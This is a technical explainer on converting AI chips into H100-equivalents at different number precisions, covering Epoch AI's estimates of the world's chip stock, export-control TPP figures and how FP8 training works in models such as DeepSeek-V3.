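Multiplying by the bit length therefore removes most of the effect of precision, but not all of it. It cancels any speedup proportional to the reduction in bits, which is a factor of 4 between 16 bits and 4, but leaves any speedup beyond that. The GB300 is 6 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, which leaves a factor of 1.5. Its successor, Rubin, is 8.75 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, which leaves a factor of 2.2.

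This means the TPP rule never gives a chip a lower H100-equivalent value than the 16-bit or 8-bit rule, apart from rounding. The H100 has the same TPP at 16 and 8 bits, so dividing another chip's highest TPP by the H100's is the same as comparing the two chips in whichever format most favors the other chip. Fixing one precision for every chip would prevent this, but the bit length would then cancel out of the division. At 16 bits, for instance, the TPP rule would become the 16-bit rule.

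In August 2026, US export regulations, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, still required exporters to state the combined TPP of the AI chips in each licence application. An exporter applying to ship 10,000 H20s would state a total TPP of 23.7 million, and dividing that by 15,800 gives about 1,500 H100e.

### Epoch AI's case for counting at 8 bits

Epoch AI uses the 8-bit rule mainly because it reflects how companies use their chips. Epoch understands that 8-bit formats are widely used for inference and also for training at the major AI labs. The claim about training is harder to check because the leading labs publish little about their methods. In a May 2025 survey, Epoch found that FP8 training was only starting to spread.

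The H100 also has no 4-bit mode, which is a practical reason not to go below 8 bits. A 4-bit count therefore needs a substitute for the H100's missing rating. The natural choice is its 8-bit speed, since the chip would have to process 4-bit numbers at that rate. On this basis, a GB200, the first Blackwell chip, counts as 10,000 / 1,979 = 5.1 H100e, twice its usual figure. That is reasonable for a company that runs its models in FP4, but not for one that trains in FP8 or BF16.

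Epoch's other argument is that the choice of precision seldom matters, because speed usually doubles when the bits halve. Dividing the 8-bit rule by the 16-bit rule shows when this is true:

(H100e at 8 bits) / (H100e at 16 bits) = (chip's 8-bit speed / chip's 16-bit speed) / 2

The factor of 2 is used because the H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The two rules give the same count for any other chip whose speed also doubles. If a chip gains no speed from 8-bit numbers, the 8-bit rule gives half the count that the other rule does, and if its speed quadruples, the 8-bit rule gives twice the count.

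The speedup from switching a chip from 16 bits to 8 has to be checked one chip at a time. Epoch AI's averages can't be used to measure it, because they come from overall trends in each format, and the formats cover different sets of chips. According to Epoch AI, chips are on average about 11 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units as in ordinary FP32, and 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. If speed doubled with each halving of bits, the second figure would be about 22, which is why these averages seem to contradict the argument.

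### Ten chips under each rule

The table applies the three rules to chips from five companies. Speeds are for dense operations, in trillions per second. The TPP column uses the legal definition, which counts FP4.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | TPP | H100e, 16-bit rule | H100e, 8-bit rule | H100e, TPP rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
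| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 624 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 320 | 640 | 5,120 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| AMD MI250X | 383 | 383 | 6,128 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | 10,672 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | 36,912 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
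| Nvidia GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 60,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 140,000 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

Epoch's argument holds for most of these chips. The move from Hopper, the H100's generation, to Blackwell does not inflate the estimate, because a GB200 counts as 2.5 H100e at both 16 and 8 bits.

The same applies to whole fleets of these chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, based on the company's power capacity and the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling, mostly Hoppers and Blackwells. Those chips all run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the 16-bit rule would give almost the same total.

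A smaller discrepancy arises because, as Epoch AI notes, Nvidia rates Blackwell GPUs about 10% higher in GB200 and GB300 systems than as standalone B200s and B300s. Epoch AI uses the higher ratings because most Blackwells are in those systems. ChinaTalk applies the resulting figure of 2.5 H100-equivalents to B200s smuggled into China, but a standalone B200 counts as only 2.3. A standalone B300 would count as about 3.4 under the TPP rule, compared with 3.8 for the GB300.

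The GB200 and the GB300 count the same under the 8-bit rule, because an 8-bit total does not include the GB300's 50% increase in dense 4-bit speed. This is an advantage over TPP for anyone worried that the stock overstates training compute.

AMD's MI250X, from 2021, has the same speed at 16 and 8 bits, so it counts as 0.39 H100e under the 16-bit rule and 0.19 under the 8-bit rule. Few of these chips remain in the counts. ChinaTalk puts Chinese purchases at about 3,000, or 582 H100e. Still, because chips like the MI250X and the TPU v4 count for less under the 8-bit rule, switching to it from the 16-bit rule slightly lowers the count for older years and makes later growth look faster.

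### Chips with uncertain ratings

For Chinese chips, the ratings are often less certain than the choice of rule. The 910B figures in the table are based on 320 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, the most commonly quoted number, but Epoch AI found versions ranging from 280 to 400. Over that range, the chip counts as 0.28 to 0.40 H100e.

Huawei's newer 910C has a 16-bit rating of about 800 teraFLOP/s, or 0.81 H100e. Epoch found no published 8-bit rating, so it assumed that the chip is roughly twice as fast at 8-bit, as the 910B is. This is a sensible guess, but it strongly affects the estimate. Epoch's best estimate is that Huawei produced about 600,000 of these chips in 2025, or 460,000 H100e. If the 910C is no faster at 8-bit than at 16-bit, the same chips would count as about 240,000 H100e.

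Published figures for the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, are inconsistent. Reports list 345 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, 512 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and a TPP of 4,493, which convert to 0.35, 0.26 and 0.28 H100e respectively. A 16-bit speed of 345 teraFLOP/s would imply a TPP of at least 5,520, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or refer to a different version of the chip. Epoch uses 0.26 H100e.

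An H100e count can understate the H20's usefulness for inference, whichever precision is used. Under all three rules, the chip counts as 0.15 H100e, so the roughly 1.5 million H20s that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies bought add only about 224,000 H100e to its total. But the H20 has unusually fast memory for its arithmetic speed, and inference often depends more on memory. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving users. An H100e count is a better guide to training, where arithmetic speed matters more.

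### Rubin's two values

Rubin is the first large exception among chips now entering data centres. It equals 4.0 H100e at 16 bits and 8.8 at 8 bits, based on Nvidia's dense ratings. Nvidia repeats these ratings in its June 2026 data sheet but describes them as preliminary upper limits.

Rubin is 4.375 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while the H100 is twice as fast, so Rubin's H100e value is about 2.2 times as high under the 8-bit rule as under the 16-bit rule. A million Rubins would add 8.8 million H100e to a count under the 8-bit rule and 4.0 million under the 16-bit rule.

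Both values are valid, one for a developer that trains in FP8 and the other for a developer that trains in BF16. Before Rubin, multiplying Epoch's H100e total by the H100's 16-bit speed gave a fairly good estimate of the world's 16-bit capacity. With Rubins in the total, that calculation counts each one as 8.8 × 990 ≈ 8,700 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, more than twice its actual rating of 4,000.

The size of the error for a whole fleet depends on how many of its chips are Rubins. A company with 400,000 GB200s and 100,000 Rubins would have 1.89 million H100e under the 8-bit rule (1.01 million from the GB200s and 0.88 million from the Rubins) and 1.41 million under the 16-bit rule. The 8-bit figure is 34% higher, although only a fifth of the chips are Rubins. If the company had only Rubins, the 8-bit figure would be about 120% higher.

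The TPP rule doesn't prevent this, because Rubin's TPP is 140,000 in both FP8 and FP4. It would be 64,000 at 16 bits, but the legal definition requires the highest value.

Rubin, like the GB300, runs 8-bit integer operations far more slowly than FP8. The June data sheet lists only 250 trillion integer operations a second, a seventieth of the FP8 speed. An analyst who used the integer rating would count a Rubin as 0.13 of an H100, less than an H20. Epoch's rule avoids this by using the higher of the two 8-bit ratings.

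### Two faulty conversions

The conversion rules work only if both chips' ratings are of the same kind. Two mistakes are especially easy to make with Nvidia's data sheets, and either can cause an error much larger than the differences between the rules' results.

One mistake is to divide a sparse rating by a dense one. Dividing the GB200's sparse 8-bit rating of 10,000 teraFLOP/s by the H100's dense 1,979 gives 5.1 H100e, twice the correct value of 2.5. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because the H100's data sheet lists only the sparse rating of 3,958. Dividing the GB200's dense 5,000 by that gives 1.3 H100e, half the correct value. A mistake in the H100's rating is worse than a mistake in another chip's, because it affects every other chip in the count.

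The other mistake is to divide a new chip's 4-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed. For the GB200, this gives 10,000 / 990 = 10.1 H100e, four times the correct value. The table shows both errors for Nvidia's three latest data-centre chips, with the error factor relative to the 8-bit rule in brackets.

| Chip | Correct H100e at 8 bits | Sparse 8-bit speed / H100's dense 8-bit speed | Dense 4-bit speed / H100's 16-bit speed |
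|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2.5 | 5.1 (2) | 10.1 (4) |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 5.1 (2) | 15.2 (6) |
| Rubin | 8.8 | no sparse 8-bit rating | 35.4 (4) |

Relative to the 16-bit rule, Rubin's error factor in the last column would be 8.75.

These errors distort growth even more than they distort totals, because they apply only to the newer chips. Suppose companies add 2 million GB200s to a stock of 5 million H100s. Counted correctly, the stock doubles to about 10 million H100e. If an analyst counts each GB200 as 10.1 H100e, the stock appears to grow fivefold, to about 25 million.

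Even careful publishers mix sparse and dense ratings. Epoch AI uses the H100 as an example of a chip that gains a lot from lower precision, and says it is 59 times as fast with 8-bit integers as in FP32. That ratio matches the sparse 8-bit rating (3,958) divided by the dense FP32 rating (67). With dense ratings for both, the H100 is about 30 times as fast.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* overstates Rubin's FP4 speedup over Blackwell Ultra, the generation of the GB300, and understates its FP8 speedup. It gives the FP4 speedup as 3.3 times, apparently by dividing Rubin's sparse 50 petaFLOP/s by the GB300's dense 15. Using dense ratings for both would give 2.3. It gives the FP8 speedup as 1.6 times, apparently by dividing an early dense rating of about 16 petaFLOP/s for Rubin by the GB300's sparse 10. Using dense ratings for both would give 3.2. A reader would conclude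 that Rubin's main improvement was in FP4, when its dense speed rose more in FP8.

Nvidia also mixes sparse and dense ratings, although it says so in a footnote. A chart in the Rubin data sheet compares how many tokens servers produce, with the Rubin server using sparse FP4 and the B200 server using dense FP4. That can be legitimate for a chart of tokens if customers would run the two servers that way. But using Rubin's sparse rating and the B200's dense rating in a chip count would make a Rubin worth 50 / 9 = 5.6 B200s, while the dense ratings give 3.9. The first figure is too high by a factor of 1.4 rather than 2 because Rubin's sparse FP4 rating is less than double its dense one.

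When a total is given in FLOP/s without a precision, the analyst has to guess which precision was used. A ChinaTalk reader pointed out a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100e if the figure is 16-bit, or about 0.8 million if it is 8-bit. ChinaTalk estimates that chips inside China total about 1.8 million H100e, excluding those that companies rent abroad. The official figure is therefore more likely to be 16-bit, but only if ChinaTalk's estimate is roughly right, and its ranges for smuggled and domestic chips are wide.

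## The world's stock of AI chips counted at 16, 8 and 4 bits

Chip makers seldom publish how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI therefore counts the world's stock by estimating how many chips of each model customers have received and multiplying that number by the model's H100-equivalent value. Number precision affects only that value. For chips sold up to late 2025, using 8-bit instead of 16-bit ratings makes almost no difference. Using 4-bit ratings, however, can make Nvidia's part of the stock look two to five times as large.

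### How Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely its chip sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to get from one to the other:

chips sold = compute revenue × that model's share of revenue / average price

Compute revenue is what Nvidia earns from AI chips and servers, excluding networking equipment. It rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. A small part comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch treats 95% to 99% of it as hardware revenue.

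The split between models comes mostly from what Nvidia tells investors. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025. Epoch assumes that each B200 brought in between $33,000 and $42,000, with a central value of about $37,000. Dividing the revenue by these values gives between 262,000 and 333,000 chips, with a central estimate of about 300,000.

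Prices are hard to determine because Nvidia negotiates them privately. Epoch relies on press reports, analysts' estimates and remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia also sells some GPUs inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per GPU above the price of the chip alone. Epoch widens its price ranges to allow for this.

In late 2025, Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers (H100s and H200s) and 6 million Blackwells through October, excluding sales to China. He was counting each of a Blackwell's two dies as a GPU, so 6 million means 3 million chips in the usual sense. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells (1.6 million B200s and 0.94 million B300s). Its Blackwell figure is 15% below Huang's 3 million, which is more than rounding can explain. Epoch may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or assumed slightly too high a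 price for Blackwell.

### Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon

Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom AI chips, and Epoch attributes roughly $12 billion to Google. It then estimates the price of each TPU from its manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin, which is probably around 60%:

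price = manufacturing cost / (1 − margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make would therefore sell for $2,500. Epoch's central price estimates are $4,100 for a TPU v6e and $12,000 for a TPU v7. Because these prices are so far apart, the estimated number of chips depends heavily on the mix of versions, which Epoch had to estimate largely from conversations with experts.

AMD reports revenue from AI GPUs and ordinary server processors as one figure. The main clue to the split is AMD's statement that AI GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, Epoch combines other analysts' estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch's figure is close to the top of that range because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail than the others.

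Chip counts based on indirect evidence can be far off. In January 2026, Epoch estimated from the size of Amazon's data centres and other clues that the company had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch adopted that number. The correction removed 1.1 million chips from Epoch's total, or 0.74 million H100e at about 0.67 H100e per chip.

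The table adds up the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in late January 2026, before the Amazon correction. All figures use dense 8-bit ratings.

| Designer | Millions of H100e sold by late 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4 | 63% |
| Google | 3.1 | 17% |
| Amazon | 1.9 | 10% |
| AMD | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 4% |
| Total | 18.1 | 100% |

### The world total

The 18.1 million H100e in the table is consistent with the more than 15 million that Epoch AI announced in January 2026. It leaves out the last weeks of 2025 because the accounts behind the Nvidia and Google estimates ended in late October and early November. Subtracting the excess Trainium2 chips and extending Nvidia's and Google's sales to the end of December at the same rate gives about 19.7 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, gives a rounded total of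 20 million for the end of 2025.

Epoch estimated that the world's stock of AI chips totaled about 16 million H100e at the end of September 2025. In November 2026, it estimated that 8-bit capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year. If that growth rate roughly covers the year to September 2026, the stock had reached about 42 million H100e by then.

Epoch AI counts a chip once the maker has delivered it, so the total includes chips that are not yet running. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, or 12 million if it is two.

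Retirements matter much less. Epoch doesn't subtract chips that owners have scrapped or switched off, but the chips in its database from 2022 and 2023 add up to only about 1.6 million H100e. Even if owners had retired all of them, the total for the end of 2025 would be 8% lower.

Some omissions make the total too low. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, Intel's AI chips, and those of start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. It thinks all the designers it omits account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

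### How fast the stock is growing

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which means it doubled every seven months. In October 2026, it reported a slower rate in "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months", which found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023.

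The two estimates cover different periods, and much of the gap between them comes from 2023, when demand for H100s surged after the release of ChatGPT. Both measure growth in new sales, and growth in the total stock follows with a delay. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin by the end of its July quarter but had begun shipping it by October 2026.

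Growth in H100e can come from more chips or from faster ones. In Epoch's January table, Google received about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, equivalent to 0.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's TPU shipments for its third fiscal quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, equivalent to 2 million H100e. The number of chips had hardly changed, but their combined computing power was 2.5 times as high.

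A change of precision explains very little of the growth up to that point. The TPU v4 and AMD's MI250X would count double under the 16-bit rule, but they make up only about 45,000 H100e in the January table, so switching to it would raise the world total by a quarter of one percent.

### Recounting Nvidia's chips

The table shows how the total for Nvidia's main chips changes when an analyst uses 4-bit ratings instead. It converts Epoch's modelled shipments up to October 2025 in four ways, using Nvidia's ratings for GB200 and GB300 systems. It leaves out A100s and the chips Nvidia made for China, which would add about 0.7 million H100e at 8 bits. The last column shows how much each total grew in the first ten months of 2025.

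| Rating used for Blackwell | H100 rating it is divided by | 4.3 million Hoppers | 1.6 million B200s | 0.94 million B300s | Total, millions of H100e | Growth in ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit | Dense 16-bit | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 2.6 times |
| Dense 8-bit | Dense 8-bit | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 2.6 times |
| Dense 4-bit | Dense 8-bit | 4.3 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 19.5 | 4.2 times |
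| Sparse 4-bit | Dense 16-bit | 4.3 | 32.3 | 19.0 | 55.6 | 7.3 times |

The first two totals are the same, but the fleet's speed is 1.06 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16 bits and 2.12 × 10²² FLOP/s at 8 bits.

In the third total, each B200 counts for twice as much as before, and each B300 for three times as much. The resulting 19.5 million is a fair measure of peak speed for running models in FP4, but the same chips count as 10.7 million for training in FP8 or BF16.

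The last total, 55.6 million, comes from dividing Blackwell's advertised 20 petaFLOP/s by the H100's dense 16-bit rating, which makes each Blackwell count for eight times as much as it should. The fleet's total is only 5.2 times as high as it should be because each Hopper still counts as one.

Quarterly sales are even more sensitive to the choice of precision, because Nvidia switched from selling mostly Hoppers to selling mostly Blackwells within a year. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, its sales of these three types of chip grew threefold in H100e at either 16 or 8 bits. With dense 4-bit ratings for Blackwell, they seem to have grown 7.6-fold. If Blackwell's sparse 4-bit ratings are divided by the H100's 16-bit rating, they appear to have grown 23-fold.

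### Is precision a bigger problem than the chip count?

Epoch's uncertainty about Nvidia's sales is small compared with these differences. Its range for B300 sales in the third quarter of 2025, for instance, is 461,000 to 638,000. The fleet would total 9.1 million H100e at 8 bits if every quarterly estimate for Hoppers, B200s and B300s were at the bottom of its 90% range, and 12.6 million if every estimate were at the top.

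Even with the lowest chip numbers, the dense 4-bit count is 16.6 million, which is outside that range. Using 4-bit ratings by mistake therefore causes a larger error than getting all of Nvidia's sales wrong in the same direction. Replacing Epoch's model with the shipments Huang disclosed has an even smaller effect, raising the 8-bit total by 8% to 11.6 million.

Uncertainty about chip counts matters more for companies other than Nvidia. Most of Epoch's ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and its first estimate for Trainium2 was too high by a factor of 1.8. That error is about as large as the effect of switching Nvidia's fleet to dense 4-bit ratings, but it applied to only about a tenth of the world total.

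The number of chips in operation affects the estimated world total far more than the choice between 16 and 8 bits. A one-quarter installation delay lowers the 2025 total by 20%, while that choice changes it by well under 5%, even if Huawei's 910C turns out to be no faster at 8 bits than at 16.

### Growth at a fixed precision and at the best available one

Analysts can also measure growth by giving every chip its highest rating at any precision, so the rating moves from 16 to 8 bits when new hardware allows it. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with using one precision throughout. They used dense ratings to measure the growth of the leading systems in a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025.

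| Leading systems | 16-bit | 8-bit, from July 2021 | Best of 32, 16 and 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | 2.54 times a year | 2.60 | 2.55 |
| Companies only | 2.69 | 3.17 | 3.00 |

For all owners together, the choice of precision makes little difference to overall growth because two effects cancel out. With the best available precision, speed per chip grew faster (1.77 times a year instead of 1.60), but the number of chips per system grew more slowly (1.46 times a year instead of 1.60). The likely reason is that supercomputers rank differently under the two measures, so the leading systems are not exactly the same.

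The effect of precision is easier to see among company-owned systems, where the number of chips grew at almost the same rate under both measures. Speed per chip grew 1.50 times a year at 16 bits and 1.65 times at the best available precision. Total speed grew 2.69 and 3.00 times a year, respectively. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. But over the study's roughly six years, it compounds to a factor of about two, which is what a single move from 16-bit to 8-bit ratings should add.

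Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit speed for their main results. They pointed out that few developers trained in 8 bits in the early 2020s, so the best available rating would have overstated what those systems could do in practice. Extending the faster trend would also assume that developers keep moving to fewer bits. They acknowledged that a 16-bit measure misses the real gains of companies that did move to 8 bits.

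Precision had a larger effect on their comparison of countries. At 16 bits, the American systems in the data had 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and the Chinese ones 1.9 × 10²⁰, a ratio of about 5 to 1. In H100e, which they calculated by dividing each system's speed at its lowest supported precision by the H100's 8-bit speed, the totals were 850,000 and 110,000, or about 8 to 1. A system with only a 16-bit rating gets half as many H100e as it would if its speed were divided by the H100's 16-bit speed. Chinese reports often leave out the type of chip or the precision, so missing 8-bit ratings probably explain much of the gap between the two ratios.

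### Adding a million Rubins

The 16-bit and 8-bit totals match closely now, but they will diverge once owners install large numbers of Rubins, which are more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The table adds a hypothetical million Rubins to the Nvidia fleet above. Figures are in millions of H100e, and some sums differ by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Rating used for new chips / H100 rating | Fleet in October 2025 | A million Rubins | New total | Increase |
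|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit / dense 16-bit | 10.7 | 4.0 | 14.8 | 38% |
| Dense 8-bit / dense 8-bit | 10.7 | 8.8 | 19.6 | 83% |
| Dense 4-bit / dense 8-bit | 19.5 | 17.7 | 37.2 | 91% |
| Sparse 4-bit / dense 16-bit | 55.6 | 50.5 | 106.1 | 91% |

The 8-bit total is now a third higher than the 16-bit total. With R million Rubins, the ratio between them is:

(8-bit total) / (16-bit total) = (10.7 + 8.8R) / (10.7 + 4.0R)

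The ratio is about 1.6 with 3 million Rubins and 1.8 with 5 million. The ratio for the world's stock will change more slowly because that stock is larger. If the world had about 42 million H100e in autumn 2026, the first million Rubins would make the 8-bit total only about 10% higher than the 16-bit total.

The effect will appear sooner in sales growth. If Nvidia sells a million GB300s in one quarter and a million Rubins in a later one, its sales grow by a factor of 3.5 in 8-bit H100e but only 1.6 at 16 bits. Epoch's growth rate could therefore rise even if the number of chips sold did not, and developers who train in BF16 would get less than half the apparent gain.

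## Training models in 8-bit arithmetic

Epoch AI counts chips by their 8-bit speed, so its total measures training capacity directly only if developers train in 8 bits. Few developers had published work on 8-bit training before December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), who work at DeepSeek, write in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that no large open-source model had previously been trained using FP8, an 8-bit number format. By August 2026 the method had reached small laboratories. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to train a 2-billion-parameter model on consumer GPUs with less than $7,000 of computing time.

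"8-bit training" is a form of mixed-precision training, with FP8 for most of the matrix multiplications.

### One training step

The software keeps a master copy of every parameter in 16 or 32 bits and makes temporary 8-bit copies for the multiplications. One step goes as follows:

1. Scale: the software finds the largest absolute value in a group of numbers and divides the whole group by a scale factor, so that the largest number becomes 448, the top of the E4M3 range.
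2. Round: it replaces each scaled number with the nearest FP8 value.
3. Multiply: the chip multiplies pairs of FP8 numbers.
4. Accumulate: the chip adds up the products in a wider format, ideally FP32.
5. Rescale: it multiplies the total by the scale factors of both groups and writes the result in BF16.
6. Update: once the gradients are ready, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) adds a small change to each master parameter.

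In symbols, the first two steps are:

scale factor = largest absolute value in the group / 448

stored value = (original value / scale factor), rounded to FP8

Suppose a layer has two inputs, 1.4 and 0.22, and two parameters, 0.07 and −0.032. The exact result is 1.4 × 0.07 − 0.22 × 0.032 = 0.09096. The scale factors are 1.4 / 448 = 0.003125 for the inputs and 0.07 / 448 = 0.00015625 for the parameters. Scaling turns the inputs into 448 and 70.4 and the parameters into 448 and −204.8. E4M3 cannot represent 70.4 or −204.8, so they round to 72 and −208. The chip then computes 448 × 448 − 72 × 208 = 185,728, and multiplying by both scale factors gives 0.0907. The result is off by 0.3%, although rounding changed two of the four numbers by about 2%. In a sum of thousands of products, many of the rounding errors also cancel.

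Steps 1 to 5 happen for each of the three matrix multiplications that a layer needs in training.

The master copy of the weights keeps small updates from being lost to rounding, which is a bigger danger in FP8 than in BF16. Near 0.3, neighbouring E4M3 values differ by 0.03125. If updates of 0.0005 add up in the master copy, the FP8 copy moves to the next value only about once every 60 updates.

A model in "8-bit training" takes up much more than 8 bits per parameter. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, gives a typical set-up that uses FP32 for the master parameters and gradients, and BF16 for two running averages that the optimizer keeps for each parameter. The master copy and the averages alone take up 8 bytes (64 bits) per parameter. FP8 saves memory mainly on the activations that the chip stores for the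 backward pass. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, it saves about 16 of 131 gigabytes of activations per GPU.

### How 8-bit training fails

A scale factor that is too small can make numbers overflow. In MXFP8, the 8-bit block-scaled format that Blackwell chips support directly, each block's scale factor must be a power of two, so the software has to round the ideal factor up or down. If the largest number in a block is 500, for example, the ideal factor is 500 / 448 = 1.12. Rounding it down to 1 leaves 500 out of range, so the software cuts it to the maximum, 448, an error of 10%. Rounding it up to 2 gives 250, which FP8 stores as 256, and rescaling gives 512, an error of 2.4%.

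In *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8*, Mishra, Stosic and colleagues (2025) found that their 843-million-parameter models trained worse in MXFP8 than in BF16 when scale factors were rounded down, as the industry standard for the format in effect does. Rounding up removed the problem, which they suspect was caused by overflow.

Small numbers can also be lost. The smallest positive E4M3 value is about 0.002, so after scaling, any number less than about 1/459,000 of the group's largest becomes zero. Numbers between that threshold and about 1/29,000 of the largest are stored with fewer digits. Early FP8 recipes therefore stored gradients in E5M2, which has a wider range. Smaller scaling groups make the extra range unnecessary. Mishra and colleagues found little difference between the two layouts for gradients in their 843-million-parameter model, but E5M2 was clearly worse in one with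 8 billion parameters.

Outliers, a few numbers far larger than the rest, make both problems harder to avoid. If most values in a table are around 0.01 and one is 1,000, a single scale factor for the whole table turns 1,000 into 448 and 0.01 into 0.0045, which FP8 stores with an error of 13%. A value of 0.002 rounds to zero. In a separate group with its own scale factor and a largest value of 0.02, FP8 would store 0.01 exactly and 0.002 with an error of 1.8%.

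Outliers can also grow from layer to layer inside a model. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes this happening at the input to the attention mechanism in early experiments. The developers added a normalisation step there, which kept the values in a narrower range, and wrote software to track how many numbers FP8 rounded to zero in each layer.

Nvidia's *Floating-Point 8* describes an older method, delayed scaling, that sets the scale factor from the largest values in previous training steps. This is convenient because the factor is available in advance. However, one spike distorts the factors for several steps and can make training diverge, meaning that the model's error grows instead of shrinking. Newer methods set the factor from the largest current value.

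Nvidia's Hopper GPUs nominally add up FP8 products in FP32, but *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) found that the hardware of the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, kept only about 14 bits of the running total. At that precision, a total above 8,192 can hold only whole numbers. The chip drops the remaining digits instead of rounding, so adding 0.9 to such a total changes nothing. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%.

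### DeepSeek-V3's recipe

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is the precision DeepSeek used for each part of the work:

| Part of the work | Format |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications in the linear layers, forward and backward | FP8 (E4M3) |
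| Attention, normalisation, choice of experts, input embedding and output layer | BF16 or FP32 |
| Master parameters and accumulated gradients | FP32 |
| The optimizer's running averages | BF16 |
| Activations stored for the backward pass | mostly FP8, with a 12-bit format after attention |
| Activations sent to experts (sub-networks) on other GPUs | FP8 |
| Results sent back from the experts | BF16 |

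DeepSeek limited the effect of outliers by scaling numbers in small groups. Each run of 128 activations from one token has its own scale factor, as does each 128 × 128 block of parameters. An outlier among the activations can therefore affect at most 127 other numbers. The small groups also let DeepSeek use the more precise E4M3 layout everywhere, including for gradients.

To make up for the H800's imprecise accumulation, the software moves the running total to the GPU's general-purpose units after every 128 products and continues the sum there in true FP32. The groups are also 128 numbers long, so the software can apply the scale factors at the same time. Another part of the chip keeps multiplying during this step, which hides most of the delay. Zhao and colleagues still list the extra data movement as a limit on efficiency and ask for chips that apply the scale factors inside the matrix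 units, a feature that Blackwell has.

DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on two smaller models, one with 16 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and the other with 230 billion parameters trained on about 0.9 trillion. For both models, the FP8 run's loss (the prediction error that training reduces) stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 run's, a difference DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training. The comparison does not cover the 671-billion-parameter model or the last 13 trillion or so of its training tokens.

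Another of DeepSeek's tests shows that a small change in how values are grouped for scaling can make training fail. In the backward pass, the software reads the activations in the other direction, so it has to regroup and rescale them. Square blocks would avoid this work because the same groups can be used in both directions. When DeepSeek tried them for the multiplication that passes the error back through the layers, a 16-billion-parameter model diverged in a run of about 300 billion tokens.

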